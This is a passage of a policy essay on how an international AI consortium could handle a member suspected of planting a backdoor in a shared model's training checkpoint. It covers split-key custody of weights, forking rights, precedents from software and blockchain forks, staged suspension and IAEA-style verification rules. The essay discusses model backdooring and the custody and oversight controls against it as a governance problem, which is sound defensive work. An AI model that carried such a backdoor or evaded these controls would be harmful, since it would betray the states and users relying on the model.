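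The draft treaty has no procedure for withdrawal or suspension. It makes enforcement of the project's agreements a major decision, which needs two thirds of the votes. The United States has 52%, and the draft doesn't stop an accused member from voting, so nobody could win such a vote against it. The other founders would have to rely on their key shares and kill switches instead.

Some of this might come later, since Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its treaty as an interim arrangement. Forethought also calls the note work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. The treaty is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that countries founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. According to the note, Intelsat's interim agreements ruled out regional systems, but the definitive agreements, which took effect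 in 1973, included a procedure for setting up separate systems. That was nine years after Intelsat was founded, and an AI consortium with a suspect checkpoint on day 80 couldn't wait that long for an exit clause.

### Splitting a key among four members

Threshold custody lets a large enough group of members recover a secret, while any smaller group learns nothing about it. The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the secret on a curve. Two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola, so four members who want any three of them to be able to recover the secret would use a parabola.

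Here is a toy version with arithmetic modulo 17. Let the key be 6. The members choose two random numbers, 1 and 5, and form

f(x) = 6 + 1·x + 5·x² (mod 17)

The key is the curve's value at x = 0. Each member receives one other point: A gets f(1) = 12, B gets f(2) = 11, C gets f(3) = 3 and D gets f(4) = 5.

Suppose that A, C and D want to open the file without B. For their three points, algebra gives

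key = 2·f(1) − 2·f(3) + f(4) = 24 − 6 + 5 = 23

and 23 is 6 modulo 17. If only A and C try, they get as far as key = 18 + f(4). D's number could be anything from 0 to 16, so every possible key is still equally likely. A real key has 256 bits, which puts guessing out of the question.

Whoever chooses the random numbers also knows the key. To avoid this, each member can choose a random curve and privately send every member one point on it. Each member then adds up the points it receives, which gives it one point on the sum of the four curves. The value of that summed curve at 0 is a key that nobody has seen.

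With a threshold of three out of four members, B can neither take the weights alone nor stop the others from opening the day 40 checkpoint for a rollback. If all four had to agree, an accused member could freeze the project, and if two were enough, B and one ally could take the model.

Suspending B also gives each of the other three a veto, because they can now open the file only if they all agree. They could encrypt the weights again under a new key that any two of them can use. They would also need to delete the old encrypted files and their old shares, because B's share and two of theirs would still open those files.

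Members can use the same idea to approve actions. Blockchain Commons (2025) describes signature schemes for decisions that need a quorum and that no administrator can override. Engineers could build a system that releases a checkpoint only when it receives such a signature. In one of these schemes, FROST, the signature doesn't show which members approved. That might protect a small country from a powerful neighbour's anger, but it would also hide who approved a release that went wrong.

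#### What the key does not protect

A split key protects files in storage but not during training, when the processors need the weights in usable form. The weights are then exposed for the whole run to whoever controls the machines. Likewise, if three members decrypt a file on an ordinary computer, its operator can save a copy and never need the others again. To prevent this, the members would have to run both training and decryption on hardware they guard together. A kill switch can't recall a copy that somebody has already made.

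Under threshold custody, a forking right also depends on the other members' promise to help. If A wants to leave, two of the remaining three have to contribute their shares, and A may be leaving because it doesn't trust them. Two outside custodians could each hold an extra share and release it to a member whose notice period had expired. But a single member could then open the file with both custodians' help, so the arrangement is only as secure as the custodians are.

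### Dangerous copies and stolen ones

The strongest reason to refuse a forking right is that a fork puts a powerful model under the sole control of a new owner, who can fine-tune away its refusals. Nobody can take the copy back. Under Forethought's draft treaty, a model is secure only if nobody can realistically alter it into an unsafe one. A model probably could not meet that definition once a departing state had the weights.

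If every member already has a copy, as in Tapestry, a departure removes one holder from shared oversight without adding a new one. This is a smaller loss than adding a holder, and expelling a member without a forking right would cause it too. Members of a consortium with locked weights could agree in advance that the right lapses once tests show that the model has certain dangerous abilities, and that members who leave after that receive money or continued access instead. The rule would have to be fixed and name the tests, because otherwise the majority could claim to have found a danger whenever a member wanted to leave.

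The leaver could also promise to keep the consortium's safety rules and accept inspections. These promises would have some value, but a government that has just left one agreement may not feel strongly bound by another.

Even a well-meaning leaver makes theft easier. Suppose, for illustration, that a spy has a 3% chance each year of stealing any one member's secrets, independently of the others. With a key split among four members, the spy needs three shares, and the chance of getting them is

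4 × 0.03³ × 0.97 + 0.03⁴ ≈ 0.01%

If A leaves with a complete copy and guards it just as well, the spy has a 3% chance of stealing it from A alone, which is almost 300 times as high. The real difference would be much smaller, because the figures ignore the training machines, where the weights are exposed anyway, and because a spy who can steal from one member can probably steal from its allies too. Even so, a consortium that relies on threshold custody should treat each fork as a serious loss of security. Forethought counts the larger number of actors among the drawbacks of an international project for the same reason.

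The procedure for releasing a copy could itself be abused. An insider could forge an exit notice, or a government could announce that it was leaving, collect the weights and then change its mind. A notice period and a handover in front of the other members' engineers would help prevent forgery. To discourage false departures, the agreement could bar a member from rejoining for some years after it receives its copy.

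### A copy without the machines to use it

A member with the legal right to continue alone may lack the computing power or money to do so. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. They estimate that in October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips and the other G7 countries had 79,000 combined. They project that a leading cluster will cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028.

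Intelsat's founding shows how a threat to leave fails when everybody knows it cannot be carried out. According to Forethought, European governments considered threatening to set up a rival satellite system, realised they lacked the technology, and negotiated for the best terms they could get.

A fork is still useful to a member that can't train frontier models, because running and adapting a model takes far fewer resources than building one. Abecassis and colleagues note that a single facility can handle specialised fine-tuning and everyday use. A small member could therefore leave with a finished model and keep its hospitals or tax office running on it for years. Nobody else could switch the model off, though it would fall behind newer ones.

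Leaving in the middle of a run is much harder. On day 80, a member with a quarter of the consortium's machines would need another 80 days to do the remaining 20 days of training. Renting machines abroad would be faster, but the member would then depend on their owner instead of its partners. Two members could leave together and share the work. The agreement could also entitle a departing member to a fixed amount of time on the shared cluster, but that member would have to be willing to run its model on its former partners' machines.

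### Forking from day 80 or from day 40

The agreement also has to settle whether a departing member may take the disputed checkpoint from day 80 or only the one from day 40, the last that all four members signed. The table reuses the illustrative figures from the rollback calculation and assumes that a lone member pays the same price per unit of computing as the consortium.

| | Fork from day 80 | Fork from day 40 |
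|---|---|---|
| Chance that the copy was already tampered with, if p = 15% | 15% | 4.5% |
| Training left | 20 days, $200 million | 60 days, $600 million |
| Time needed with a quarter of the machines | 80 days | 240 days |
| Status | In dispute | Signed by all four members |

A member that leaves alone would pay an extra $400 million to take the safer day 40 copy instead of day 80. This would cut its risk of a backdoor by 10.5 percentage points, which is worthwhile only if a backdoor would cost it more than about $3.8 billion. In a joint rollback it would pay only a quarter of the extra amount, so the threshold falls to about $950 million. A member that would have voted for day 40 inside the consortium may therefore take day 80 when it leaves, and end up running the checkpoint it was worried about. These estimates assume a clean rerun and ignore the cost of delay, so they make day 40 look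 better than it is.

B's position is different, because it will want the day 80 checkpoint whether it is innocent or guilty. If the others go back to day 40 while B continues from day 80, B starts 40 days of training ahead of its former partners, which would be a large reward for sabotage. But refusing B the checkpoint would make an innocent member forfeit work it helped to pay for.

If the weights are under threshold custody, the members could compromise by releasing the day 80 checkpoint to B only on day 120, when their own rerun reaches the same point. B would keep its share of the work but lose its head start. B should also have to tell its users where the model came from, because poisoning by an outsider would endanger them as much as poisoning by B. These measures don't help if B already has its own copy.

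For everyone else, the simplest default is the newest checkpoint that all members signed before anyone made an accusation. A member then can't change what the others may take by raising an alarm, and nobody has to decide who was right about day 80. But members may be tempted to withhold signatures, because a member that signs nothing recent leaves its partners with only an old model to fork from. A deadline would mostly prevent this. If a member hasn't named a specific fault within ten days of receiving a checkpoint and its records, its silence could count as a signature.

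## What forks have done in open-source software and blockchains

A forking right could influence a consortium even if nobody used it, because members who can leave with a working model are harder to ignore. Open-source developers have had such a right for decades. Nyman and Lindman (2013) argue in *Code Forking, Governance, and Sustainability in Open Source Software* that the mere possibility of a fork restrains the people who run a project, because developers they neglect can take the code and leave.

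When Oracle was about to take over the MySQL database, its original developer, Michael Widenius, copied the code and started MariaDB. In 2010, long-time contributors to OpenOffice left to start LibreOffice. These cases show that developers can carry out a threat to fork, but not that the threat ever changed a leader's mind. That effect is hard to test because a threat that works leaves no fork to count.

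At least one explicit attempt to change a leader's mind failed. In August 2023 HashiCorp put Terraform, a tool for managing cloud computers, under a licence that restricted commercial use. Critics published a manifesto asking it to reconsider, which more than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals signed. HashiCorp kept the new licence, and 15 days after the change the critics launched a fork called OpenTofu. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024) found that 31 regular contributors from 11 organisations worked on the fork in its first year, and none of them had contributed to Terraform before.

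That is encouraging for a member that would have to leave without its partners' engineers. But newcomers to Terraform could learn how it worked by reading its code, which nobody can do with a model's weights, and they could develop it on ordinary computers.

### How often forks survive

A threat to leave is credible only if forks have a reasonable chance of lasting. In *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks*, Robles and González-Barahona (2012) searched about 1,500 English Wikipedia pages and found 220 software forks. The most common motive was technical (27.3%), usually because the original developers had refused a feature. Another 20.0% of the forks continued a project that its owners had abandoned or might abandon. Developers who wanted more say for the community started 13.2%, and quarrels within the team led to 7.3%. Legal problems, commercial strategy and experiments explained most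 of the rest. The categories don't include suspicion of sabotage. The nearest equivalents to a tampering dispute are the forks over community control and team quarrels, which together make up about a fifth of the sample.

*How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?* (Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2020) used software to find 15,306 GitHub forks that had become separate projects.

| Outcome | Robles and González-Barahona | Zhou and colleagues |
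|---|---|---|
| Both versions stayed active | 43.6% | 4.7% |
| The fork outlasted the original | 29.8% | 47.6% |
| The fork did not outlast the original | 13.8% | 40.8% |
| Both ended | 8.7% | Not counted separately |
| The two reunited | 3.2% | Not counted separately |
| The fork started from a dead project | Included above | 6.8% |

Much of the difference probably comes from the samples. Projects with a Wikipedia entry are well known and usually have many developers, while a GitHub project could be included if only three users had marked it as interesting. If two versions have only one or two volunteers each, they are unlikely to both last.

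The 29.8% in the first column also overstates the strength of forks, because in 44 of those cases, or two thirds, the original was already dead or in danger when the fork began. Of the 174 forks that remain without these cases, 116 (67%) survived, and in most of those the original survived too. So a well-known project that splits has a good chance of leaving two working versions.

Survival rates for software forks are too optimistic a guide to forks of an AI consortium, even though a consortium resembles the well-known projects in its resources. A few volunteers can keep a program alive for years at little cost, but a member continuing the illustrative run from day 80 needs $200 million just to finish it. Survival is also a low standard, because the members joined to build the best model, which none of them could afford alone. If both branches survive with half the machines each, the members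 have lost much of what they were paying for.

Forks also tend to stop sharing work with the original project. According to figures from Zhou and colleagues, 83% of forks that began from an active project never exchanged code with the original afterwards. Developers of the printer software Marlin fixed one problem two years after the developers of its fork had fixed it. Teams working on separate AI branches could miss something more serious if they don't communicate, such as a backdoor trigger that one team finds in data both used. Members could agree in advance to keep sharing security findings after a split, which would take little effort and wouldn't require sharing weights.

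### io.js and Node.js reunite

Node.js, a program for running JavaScript on servers, is the best-known recent case of a project whose fork later merged back into it. In 2014 several leading developers were frustrated by slow releases and by how little say they had under Joyent, the company that controlled the project. In December they announced a fork called io.js, to be run by its contributors, and they released the first version in January 2015.

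Joyent then agreed to hand control to an independent foundation. The io.js developers voted in May 2015 to join it, and in September, about nine months after the split, the combined project released Node.js 4.0, which included the work of both branches. The reunited project also adopted much of io.js's governance.

This case supports Nyman and Lindman better than MariaDB or LibreOffice does, because the leavers got most of what they wanted and then returned. But Joyent acted only after the fork had begun, or was at least well under way, so the fork may have been necessary. The dispute also had a remedy everyone could see, a foundation, and once it existed nobody had to establish who had been right in 2014. The consortium's members, however, could adopt a new constitution and still not know whether the day 80 checkpoint has a backdoor.

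The developers could also combine the two versions change by change and test the result. Weights that have trained separately for nine months don't divide into separate changes like this, and results were already worse in Tapestry's early experiments when its sites merged less often. A reunited AI consortium would probably have to choose one branch's weights and train them further on the other's data.

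Robles and González-Barahona found only seven cases in which forked software projects reunited, and some of those dropped one side's code. Linux, for example, once had its own version of libc, a basic software library, but later went back to the GNU project's version. The GNU developers couldn't accept many of the changes made in the meantime because nobody was sure who had written them. A consortium member that wants to bring its model back after a split should therefore continue to keep the same signed training records, because its former partners will have even more reason than the GNU developers did to refuse work of uncertain origin.

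### Redis and Valkey stay apart

Redis is a fast database that many websites use for temporary data. On 20 March 2024 the company that owns it dropped its open-source licence, because cloud providers were making money from the software without, in the company's view, contributing enough. Eight days later outside contributors launched a fork called Valkey under the Linux Foundation, a neutral non-profit, with public support from their employers. They started from Redis 7.2.4, which was still under the old licence, and nobody had to negotiate over which version to use. This is much like forking an AI model from the last checkpoint that everyone signed before a dispute.

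In the year before the change, 12 people from other companies each made at least five commits (recorded changes to the code) to Redis, and together they made 54% of all its commits. In the following six months, Foster found no outsiders who made that many. Valkey had 29 regular contributors from 10 companies, 18 of whom had worked on Redis. A consortium member that breaks an agreement could likewise keep the shared model but lose the people who knew how to improve it.

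The threat of a fork did not prevent these licence changes. Redis's owners went ahead even though they could see what had happened to Terraform and to Elasticsearch, a search engine that Amazon had forked in 2021 after a similar change. A little over a year later they returned to an open-source licence, perhaps partly because of Valkey's success. Elastic had also returned to one, after three and a half years. These reversals suggest that a successful fork can exert more pressure than the threat of one, though commercial pressures and internal arguments could have led to the same decisions.

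The reversal didn't reunite the two projects. RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) found both active in April 2026, with slightly more commits at Valkey in most months. Redis's original author had also returned to the project. Commit counts don't measure how many people use either database, and Amazon and Google, two of Valkey's backers, are RedMonk customers.

Some users have left Redis permanently. Cloud.gov, the US government's cloud platform, is requiring its customers to switch from Redis to Valkey by 15 January 2027, citing the 2024 licence change, according to Linuxiac's *US Government's Cloud.gov Drops Redis in Favor of Valkey* (2026). Redis had been open source again for more than a year by then. A consortium that restores a suspended member's rights may similarly find that the member has already made other arrangements.

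Redict, another fork from the same dispute, failed. Drew DeVault started it in March 2024 under a licence that required modified versions to stay open. He closed it in November 2026 because it had never attracted a large enough community, and advised its users to switch to Valkey, according to Linuxiac's *Redict Redis Fork Shuts Down as Valkey Gains Ground* (2026). Redict and Valkey had the same code and the same legal right to it, but Valkey also had the support of Amazon, Google and most of the experienced developers. In a consortium of four, a member that leaves alone is likely to be in Redict's position, while two or three that leave together are closer to Valkey's.

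The two surviving databases, Redis and Valkey, now duplicate a lot of work. Techzine describes a feature for reporting statistics that Redis first rejected and later built in a form similar to Valkey's. The Stack Sentinel's *Valkey vs Redis benchmark* (2026), from late November, found no clear difference in speed between the newest versions on any of six workloads. Software companies can afford to write the same feature twice, but two AI branches might each spend hundreds of millions of dollars and end up with nearly the same model.

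Users could switch between Redis and Valkey because both are public and mostly compatible, and their ability to switch put pressure on Redis's owners. In a consortium with secret weights, the main users may be the members' own ministries and hospitals, which would use whichever branch their government had chosen. Outsiders couldn't inspect either branch to see which was safer.

### Ethereum reverses a theft and splits

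Ethereum's split in 2016 is the closest historical parallel to a consortium that disagrees about a rollback, because it combined a return to an earlier state with a fork. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain together. It holds a currency called ether and smart contracts, which are programs that can hold and pay out money. The computers stay in agreement by applying the same rules. If some adopt a new rule that the others reject, the ledger splits into two with the same history up to that point.

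The split began with an investment fund:

1. In spring 2016 investors put about 12 million ether, worth roughly $150 million, into a smart contract called The DAO. They were to vote on how to invest it.
2. The contract had a bug. When an investor withdrew money, it paid out first and only then reduced the investor's balance. On 17 June an attacker used a program that asked for another payment before the balance changed, over and over, and took about 3.6 million ether.
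3. The contract's own rules held the stolen ether in a new fund for at least 27 days before the attacker could withdraw it. Meanwhile, a group of volunteers used the same bug to move the rest of the money out of danger.
4. Developers proposed a rule that would freeze the stolen money by ignoring transactions that touched it. Researchers found that this would let attackers clog the network cheaply, and the developers gave up the idea.
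5. They then proposed moving all the money to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. In an informal vote weighted by ether, 87% of the votes were in favour, but they represented only about 5.5% of all ether.
6. On 20 July, at block 1,920,000, computers running the new software made the transfer. About 85% of the network's mining power, the computing power that adds new blocks, followed them.
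7. The minority refused and kept the original ledger going. It became Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the stolen coins. An exchange began trading its currency within days.

The 27-day delay worked as an accidental quarantine. Nobody could spend the stolen money while it sat in plain view, which gave a loose community time to argue, abandon one plan and try another. The consortium's members would need a similar quarantine on day 80, but they would have to set it up themselves.

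Ethereum's new rule changed the balances of a few contracts and left a month of other people's transactions alone, so it wasn't a rollback to 16 June, though people often call it one. The change could be this narrow because a ledger stores each balance separately. A consortium can't undo only B's changes, so it has to abandon everyone's training since day 40.

The facts were also much clearer than in an unresolved tampering dispute. Anyone could read the contract and trace each stolen coin. People disagreed about whether the community should reverse a transaction the code had allowed, and many who stayed with Ethereum Classic thought it shouldn't, whatever the attacker's intentions. A fork suits this kind of disagreement because each side can follow its own rule. It is less helpful when consortium members want to know whether a model is safe, because a backdoor introduced before the split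 could be in both branches.

#### A smaller branch is easier to attack

Ethereum's rules adjust the difficulty of mining to the computing power available, so a ledger can keep running with a small share of its former machines. Ethereum Classic had this advantage, but an AI fork would lack it because training doesn't get easier when members leave.

A blockchain that loses computing power in a fork also loses protection for its ledger. Anyone who controls more than half of a blockchain's mining power can rewrite its recent history and spend the same coins twice. This is expensive on a large network and much cheaper on a small one, and attackers did it to Ethereum Classic in January 2019 and again in August 2020. An AI fork could have a similar weakness, because its owner would have fewer partners to rerun training steps and review data, and would be less likely to catch the next attack.

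After Ethereum split, both ledgers had the same history and accounts, so a payment signed for one was often valid on the other, and the recipient could copy it across and collect twice. Ethereum's developers later fixed this by including the intended chain's ID number in each signature. Consortium members that fork a model could have the same problem with their signed checkpoints and access keys. To prevent it, each branch should replace its keys on the day of the split and include its own name in everything it signs.

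An AI consortium would find it harder to deprive a wrongdoer of its gains by forking than Ethereum did. The thief lost the stolen money on the majority ledger, and the coins on Ethereum Classic were worth far less than ether because a currency has value only if other people accept it. A copied model is useful to its owner even if everybody else rejects it, so B can still run the day 80 checkpoint if A, C and D all abandon it.

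### Augur makes disputes more expensive until the system splits

Some blockchain designers have tried to use forks to settle questions of fact. Augur is a prediction market, where people bet on events such as elections. A program can hold the bets, but somebody has to report the result. In *Augur*, Peterson, Krug and colleagues (2015) leave this to owners of a token called REP, who stake their tokens on the answer they believe and lose them if a different answer prevails.

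One person, usually chosen by whoever created the market, has 24 hours to report the result and stakes some REP on it. Anyone who disagrees can raise a bond in favour of another answer. If supporters fill the bond, their answer becomes the provisional result, and the other side can raise its own bond. Later rounds last seven days each. If a round ends without a full bond, the provisional result stands.

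Suppose A is the total amount staked on all answers so far and S is the amount already staked on the challengers' answer. They need a bond of

B = 2A − 3S

When disputers fill a bond of B in Augur, the stake on their answer rises from S to S + B = 2(A − S), and the total stake on all answers rises from A to A + B = 3(A − S). The leading answer therefore always has two thirds of the stake. If it wins, the losing third would give the winners a 50% return, but Augur destroys a fifth of the losing stake, which leaves 40%. Correcting a false report is profitable at every stage, as long as the true answer wins in the end.

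The price also rises quickly. If a dispute starts with a stake of 100 REP and the same two answers alternate, the bonds are 200, 300, 600 and 1,200 REP and keep doubling, so few people will keep paying for a false answer.

Augur forks if one bond reaches 2.5% of all REP, or 275,000 of the 11 million REP in existence. The illustrative dispute would pass that threshold with its twelfth bond. The system then splits into one "universe" for each possible answer. REP holders have up to 60 days to move their tokens to one of these universes, and those who don't lose their tokens. The first universe to get half of all REP wins, and if none does, the one with the most REP at the end wins, according to The Block's *Augur v2 introduces new features* (2019).

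The design assumes that people will want to bet only in a universe where outcomes are reported truthfully, so REP in the other universes should become worthless. If an attacker has to move R tokens, each worth P dollars, into a false universe, the attack loses money whenever R · P is more than the attacker can win from the bets. This protection weakens if the bets grow much faster than the value of REP.

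#### The Moon Fork

Augur's fork mechanism has now been used, partly as an experiment. A developer had first gained community support for forcing a fork to see whether the system worked. The Lituus Foundation, which oversees Augur's development, supported a test but did not take part, according to The Defiant. The resulting "Moon Fork" came from a market about NASA's Artemis II mission, and REP holders had two months to move their tokens (The Defiant's *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets' Biggest Unanswered Question*). Staking Rewards' *AUGUR Staking* lists a token called REPV2_YES_1, which suggests that a "yes" branch exists, but the name is poor evidence of which side won.

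The fork shows that a dispute can reach the threshold and split the system. It is weaker evidence that the method finds the truth under pressure, because the dispute was about a moon mission whose outcome anyone can look up. Augur's developers have proposed a redesign that would create new REP after a fork and auction it, so that a manipulator would have to buy a dominant share twice (The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi*).

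A consortium could adopt the rising bonds. If C had to stake twice as much each time it renewed its accusation against B, it would soon stop unless it was serious. The bonds would have to depend on each member's budget, since otherwise the richest state could outspend an innocent one. Several weekly rounds followed by a 60-day fork could also take longer than the whole 100-day training run.

Augur's final step doesn't carry over because it relies on a large crowd that can find out the answer and has a reason to choose it. In an unresolved dispute, four governments would vote on a question whose answer none of them knows, and they might vote according to their alliances. B would also keep a useful model after losing the vote, so the loss meant to deter lying would be much smaller.

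### EigenLayer and faults that people can see but not prove

EigenLayer, a system built on Ethereum, defines more precisely when a fork makes sense. People who run services on it pledge tokens as security, and the system can destroy the tokens of anyone who misbehaves. A program can do this automatically only when it can check the evidence itself. In 2024 EigenLayer's developer, Eigen Labs, published a design for a token called EIGEN that could be forked in some of the other cases.

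The design depends on who can recognise a fault:

| Kind of fault | Example on a blockchain | Possible example in an AI consortium |
|---|---|---|
| A program can prove it | Someone signs two conflicting records | B signs two different hashes for the same checkpoint |
| Reasonable observers would agree on it, but no program can prove it | A price service reports that a bitcoin costs one dollar | B misses a public deadline for handing over its logs |
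| Other people can't tell whether it happened | A service ignores one user's private request | B planted a backdoor that no test can find |

For the second kind, Eigen Labs proposed a fork of the token. A service's rules must define in advance what counts as a fault. A challenger who believes that some operators broke these rules puts up a bond, which discourages baseless forks, and creates a new version of EIGEN without those operators' pledged tokens. Everyone else holds both the old tokens and the new ones. Users and exchanges then decide which version to accept. If they choose the new one, the operators are left with tokens that nobody wants.

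Eigen Labs also separated the token that operators pledge from the one that people hold and trade, so ordinary holders can ignore a dispute for a while and claim the new tokens later. Augur is stricter, and holders who don't choose a fork in time lose their tokens. A consortium's hospitals and tax offices would need the extra time that Eigen Labs allows, because they can't switch to another model within a week of a dispute between their government and its partners.

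No dispute appears to have triggered a fork of EIGEN, although in 2025 the system began destroying pledged tokens for faults that programs can prove. If anyone applied the fork to weights, it would have the same weakness as Augur's fork, because B would keep its copy.

The three kinds of fault are more useful to a consortium than the token. Tampering itself will often fall in the bottom row, where no vote or fork can reliably establish the truth. But the members can write rules about conduct in the upper two rows, such as signing every checkpoint, keeping the training logs and letting the others rerun a chosen step within 48 hours. If B then refuses a rerun in front of the other three, they can all agree that it broke the rule, even if they never find out what happened on day 50.

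## Suspending a member in stages before expulsion

A rule that B must keep logs and allow reruns does little unless refusing has consequences. Expelling B for a first refusal would be harsh, and the others would lose a partner in the middle of a run. The members also have to decide what to do if B obeys every rule but they still suspect it. Staged suspension can help in both cases, but the members need to be clear about why they are imposing it.

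### Protecting the model without blaming B

A precautionary measure against B responds to a risk and involves no finding of guilt. In the same way, a hospital may keep a nurse with a suspected infection off the ward until her test results arrive, without having to show that she is ill and without punishing her. A penalty, by contrast, is meant to hurt and is fair only if B did something to deserve it.

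A small risk can justify a precaution if the precaution is cheap. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that B tampered with the model deliberately. If it did, there is a 50% chance that it would try again during the rest of the run, and a tampered model would cost the members $5 billion. Leaving B's write access in place then has an expected cost of

0.10 × 0.50 × $5 billion = $250 million

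If other members' engineers can check B's changes and enter them by hand for $30 million, and this removes the risk, it is clearly worth doing. It would be worthwhile even if the chance that B was guilty were only 1.2%, but at that level the same argument might apply to A, C and D. The members could therefore put everyone's changes under extra review during a dispute, which would also make it less obvious whom they suspect.

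The members can tell whether a measure is a precaution or a penalty by asking if it would still protect the model had B merely been careless. Removing B's write access would, because careless engineers can break pipelines too. Fining B or barring it from voting on next year's budget wouldn't protect the model, so those measures make sense only as penalties, and an unresolved charge doesn't justify a penalty. Because B may well be innocent, a precaution should also end when the risk does, and the members should share the cost of the extra checks.

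Outsiders may still treat the measure as a verdict. In a draft paper, *The Reputational Consequences of IO Membership Suspension for Democratic Backsliding*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) studied states that international organisations suspended after coups, rigged elections and similar events. Suspended states got worse political-risk scores, lost investor confidence and were more likely to face sanctions from other organisations. Some organisations can separately stop a state from attending, speaking or voting, but the public tends to see the state as simply in or out. B would probably suffer less if the members kept the mildest measures confidential, which they could do more easily than an organisation responding to a coup.

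### A ladder for member B

No consortium has used the ladder below. It is a proposal, and its deadlines are illustrative.

| Step | Trigger | Time limit | Review | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra review of B's contributions | One member names a specific fault | 14 days | Another member's engineers check every change | Ends on time unless they find a fault |
| Loss of write access | Two members agree that the fault may lie in something B controls | 30 days, renewable once | Outside reviewers hear B within 7 days | B hands over its logs and the reruns match |
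| Loss of access to new checkpoints | B misses a deadline for logs or a rerun | 60 days | The same reviewers, every 20 days | B complies and receives the checkpoints it missed |
| Loss of votes | B still refuses 30 days later | 60 days | Arbitrators hear both sides | B complies |
| Full suspension | B still refuses after 60 days without votes, or breaks another major rule | 6 months | Arbitrators hold a full hearing | B meets written conditions that others can check |
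| Expulsion | Proof of tampering, or continued refusal throughout full suspension | Permanent | Arbitrators must confirm it | B may apply again after two years |

Extra review and the loss of write access are precautions, so a risk is enough to justify them. Every measure below them in the table requires B to have visibly broken a rule. If B hands over its logs and allows every rerun, the most it can lose over the suspicion about day 50 is write access for 60 days. Without this limit, the other members could push B towards expulsion just by continuing to suspect it.

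The other members should choose a precaution that fits the charge. If they feared that B was passing checkpoints to its army, they would want to withhold new checkpoints from B at once, and its write access would hardly matter. If B hosted the machines, it would still control the hardware after its engineers lost their passwords, so the other members would have to move the run or check many more of its steps.

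The conditions for reinstating B must be ones it can meet, such as handing over records, letting inspectors in and replacing its pipeline with one that another member also operates. They should not require B to prove that it planted nothing, which would be impossible because some backdoors may escape every feasible test.

Each restriction should expire unless the other members renew it, but as in a quarantine, any time B spends withholding records should not count toward the expiry. If the members roll back to day 40, the made-up run ends on day 140, so a 30-day loss of write access, renewed once, would cover the rest of it. The harsher steps would come much later. If B missed a deadline on day 90, it would lose its votes on day 120 and be fully suspended on day 180, 40 days after training ended. Those steps would therefore mainly affect who may deploy the model and who takes part in the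 next run.

### Acting when inspectors cannot verify

Nuclear inspectors have had a rule for unresolved suspicions since the 1970s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make them. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153, is the template for its inspection agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

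Under paragraph 19, the agency's Board of Governors may act if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that a state has diverted no material. It can do so without finding that the state built a bomb, or even that any material is missing. It must consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board.

Other paragraphs stop the state from using procedure to stall. Under paragraph 18, if the Board decides that an action is "essential and urgent" for verification, it can call on the state to act without delay, even if the two sides are already in a formal dispute. The state may take part when the Board discusses how to interpret the agreement (paragraph 21). Most disputes can go to arbitration, but paragraph 22 excludes disputes over a finding that the agency can't verify non-diversion.

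Such a finding allows the Board to use the measures in Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, where they apply. That article describes a sequence for non-compliance:

1. Inspectors report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board.
2. The Board calls on the state to remedy any non-compliance it finds.
3. It reports the matter to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.
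4. If the state doesn't correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board may cut or suspend nuclear assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment.
5. The agency may also suspend the state's membership rights, but only for persistent violations. This takes a recommendation from the Board and a two-thirds vote of the General Conference, where all members sit.

Paragraph 19 doesn't quite match the Statute, which refers to non-compliance rather than an inability to verify. VCDNP, a Vienna research centre on non-proliferation, notes that differences between the nuclear texts have led to debate about the non-compliance provisions (2022). Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat point out in *IAEA Safeguards Sanctions* that the available measures concern only nuclear assistance, so a state that receives little of it has little to lose.

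#### North Korea loses its technical assistance

The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) describes how the Board used these powers against North Korea. North Korea declared its nuclear material in May 1992, but the inspectors' analysis suggested that it also had undeclared plutonium. They asked to visit two sites that seemed to store nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection, which North Korea also refused.

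On 1 April 1993 the IAEA's Board adopted a resolution finding North Korea in non-compliance with its agreement. The Board separately found that the agency was "not able to verify" that North Korea had diverted nothing, and referred the case to the Security Council.

In May 1994 North Korea hurriedly unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that kept inspectors from reconstructing the reactor's history. A consortium member could do much the same by deleting its training logs. On 10 June the IAEA's Board suspended non-medical technical assistance to North Korea, which left the agency three days later.

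The IAEA held that the inspection agreement still bound North Korea, while North Korea claimed it no longer had to allow inspections under it. Some inspectors stayed to monitor a freeze North Korea had negotiated with the United States, until the government in Pyongyang ordered them out in December 2002. The agency never managed to verify the original declaration.

So the rule let the Board act without proving that North Korea had diverted plutonium, but it didn't make North Korea cooperate. North Korea was evidently willing to lose technical assistance. A consortium has more to withhold, because its members joined to get new checkpoints.

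The Board was slower with Iran. A resolution from IAEA (2025) lists five earlier ones, adopted between June 2020 and November 2024, in which the Board called for "essential and urgent" action. The Board did not find until 2025 that the agency couldn't verify that no nuclear material had been diverted in Iran. A consortium with a 100-day training run would need deadlines measured in days.

#### Why the phrase needs changing for AI

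A consortium shouldn't copy the "not able to verify" clause unchanged. Inspectors can weigh and measure nuclear material, and the IAEA reports how much is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is. Nobody can measure hidden behaviour in a large model that way. Even after a clean audit of A's work, the members couldn't verify that A had planted nothing, so the clause would let them suspend anyone at any time.

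They could instead tie the clause to records, so that it applies when B withholds its logs or refuses a rerun and they therefore can't verify that the recorded data and code produced a given checkpoint. An honest member can avoid triggering the clause by cooperating. A lost log would still be ambiguous because machines fail, so the members should require copies at two sites and treat the loss of both as a breach.

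### Turkey and the F-35

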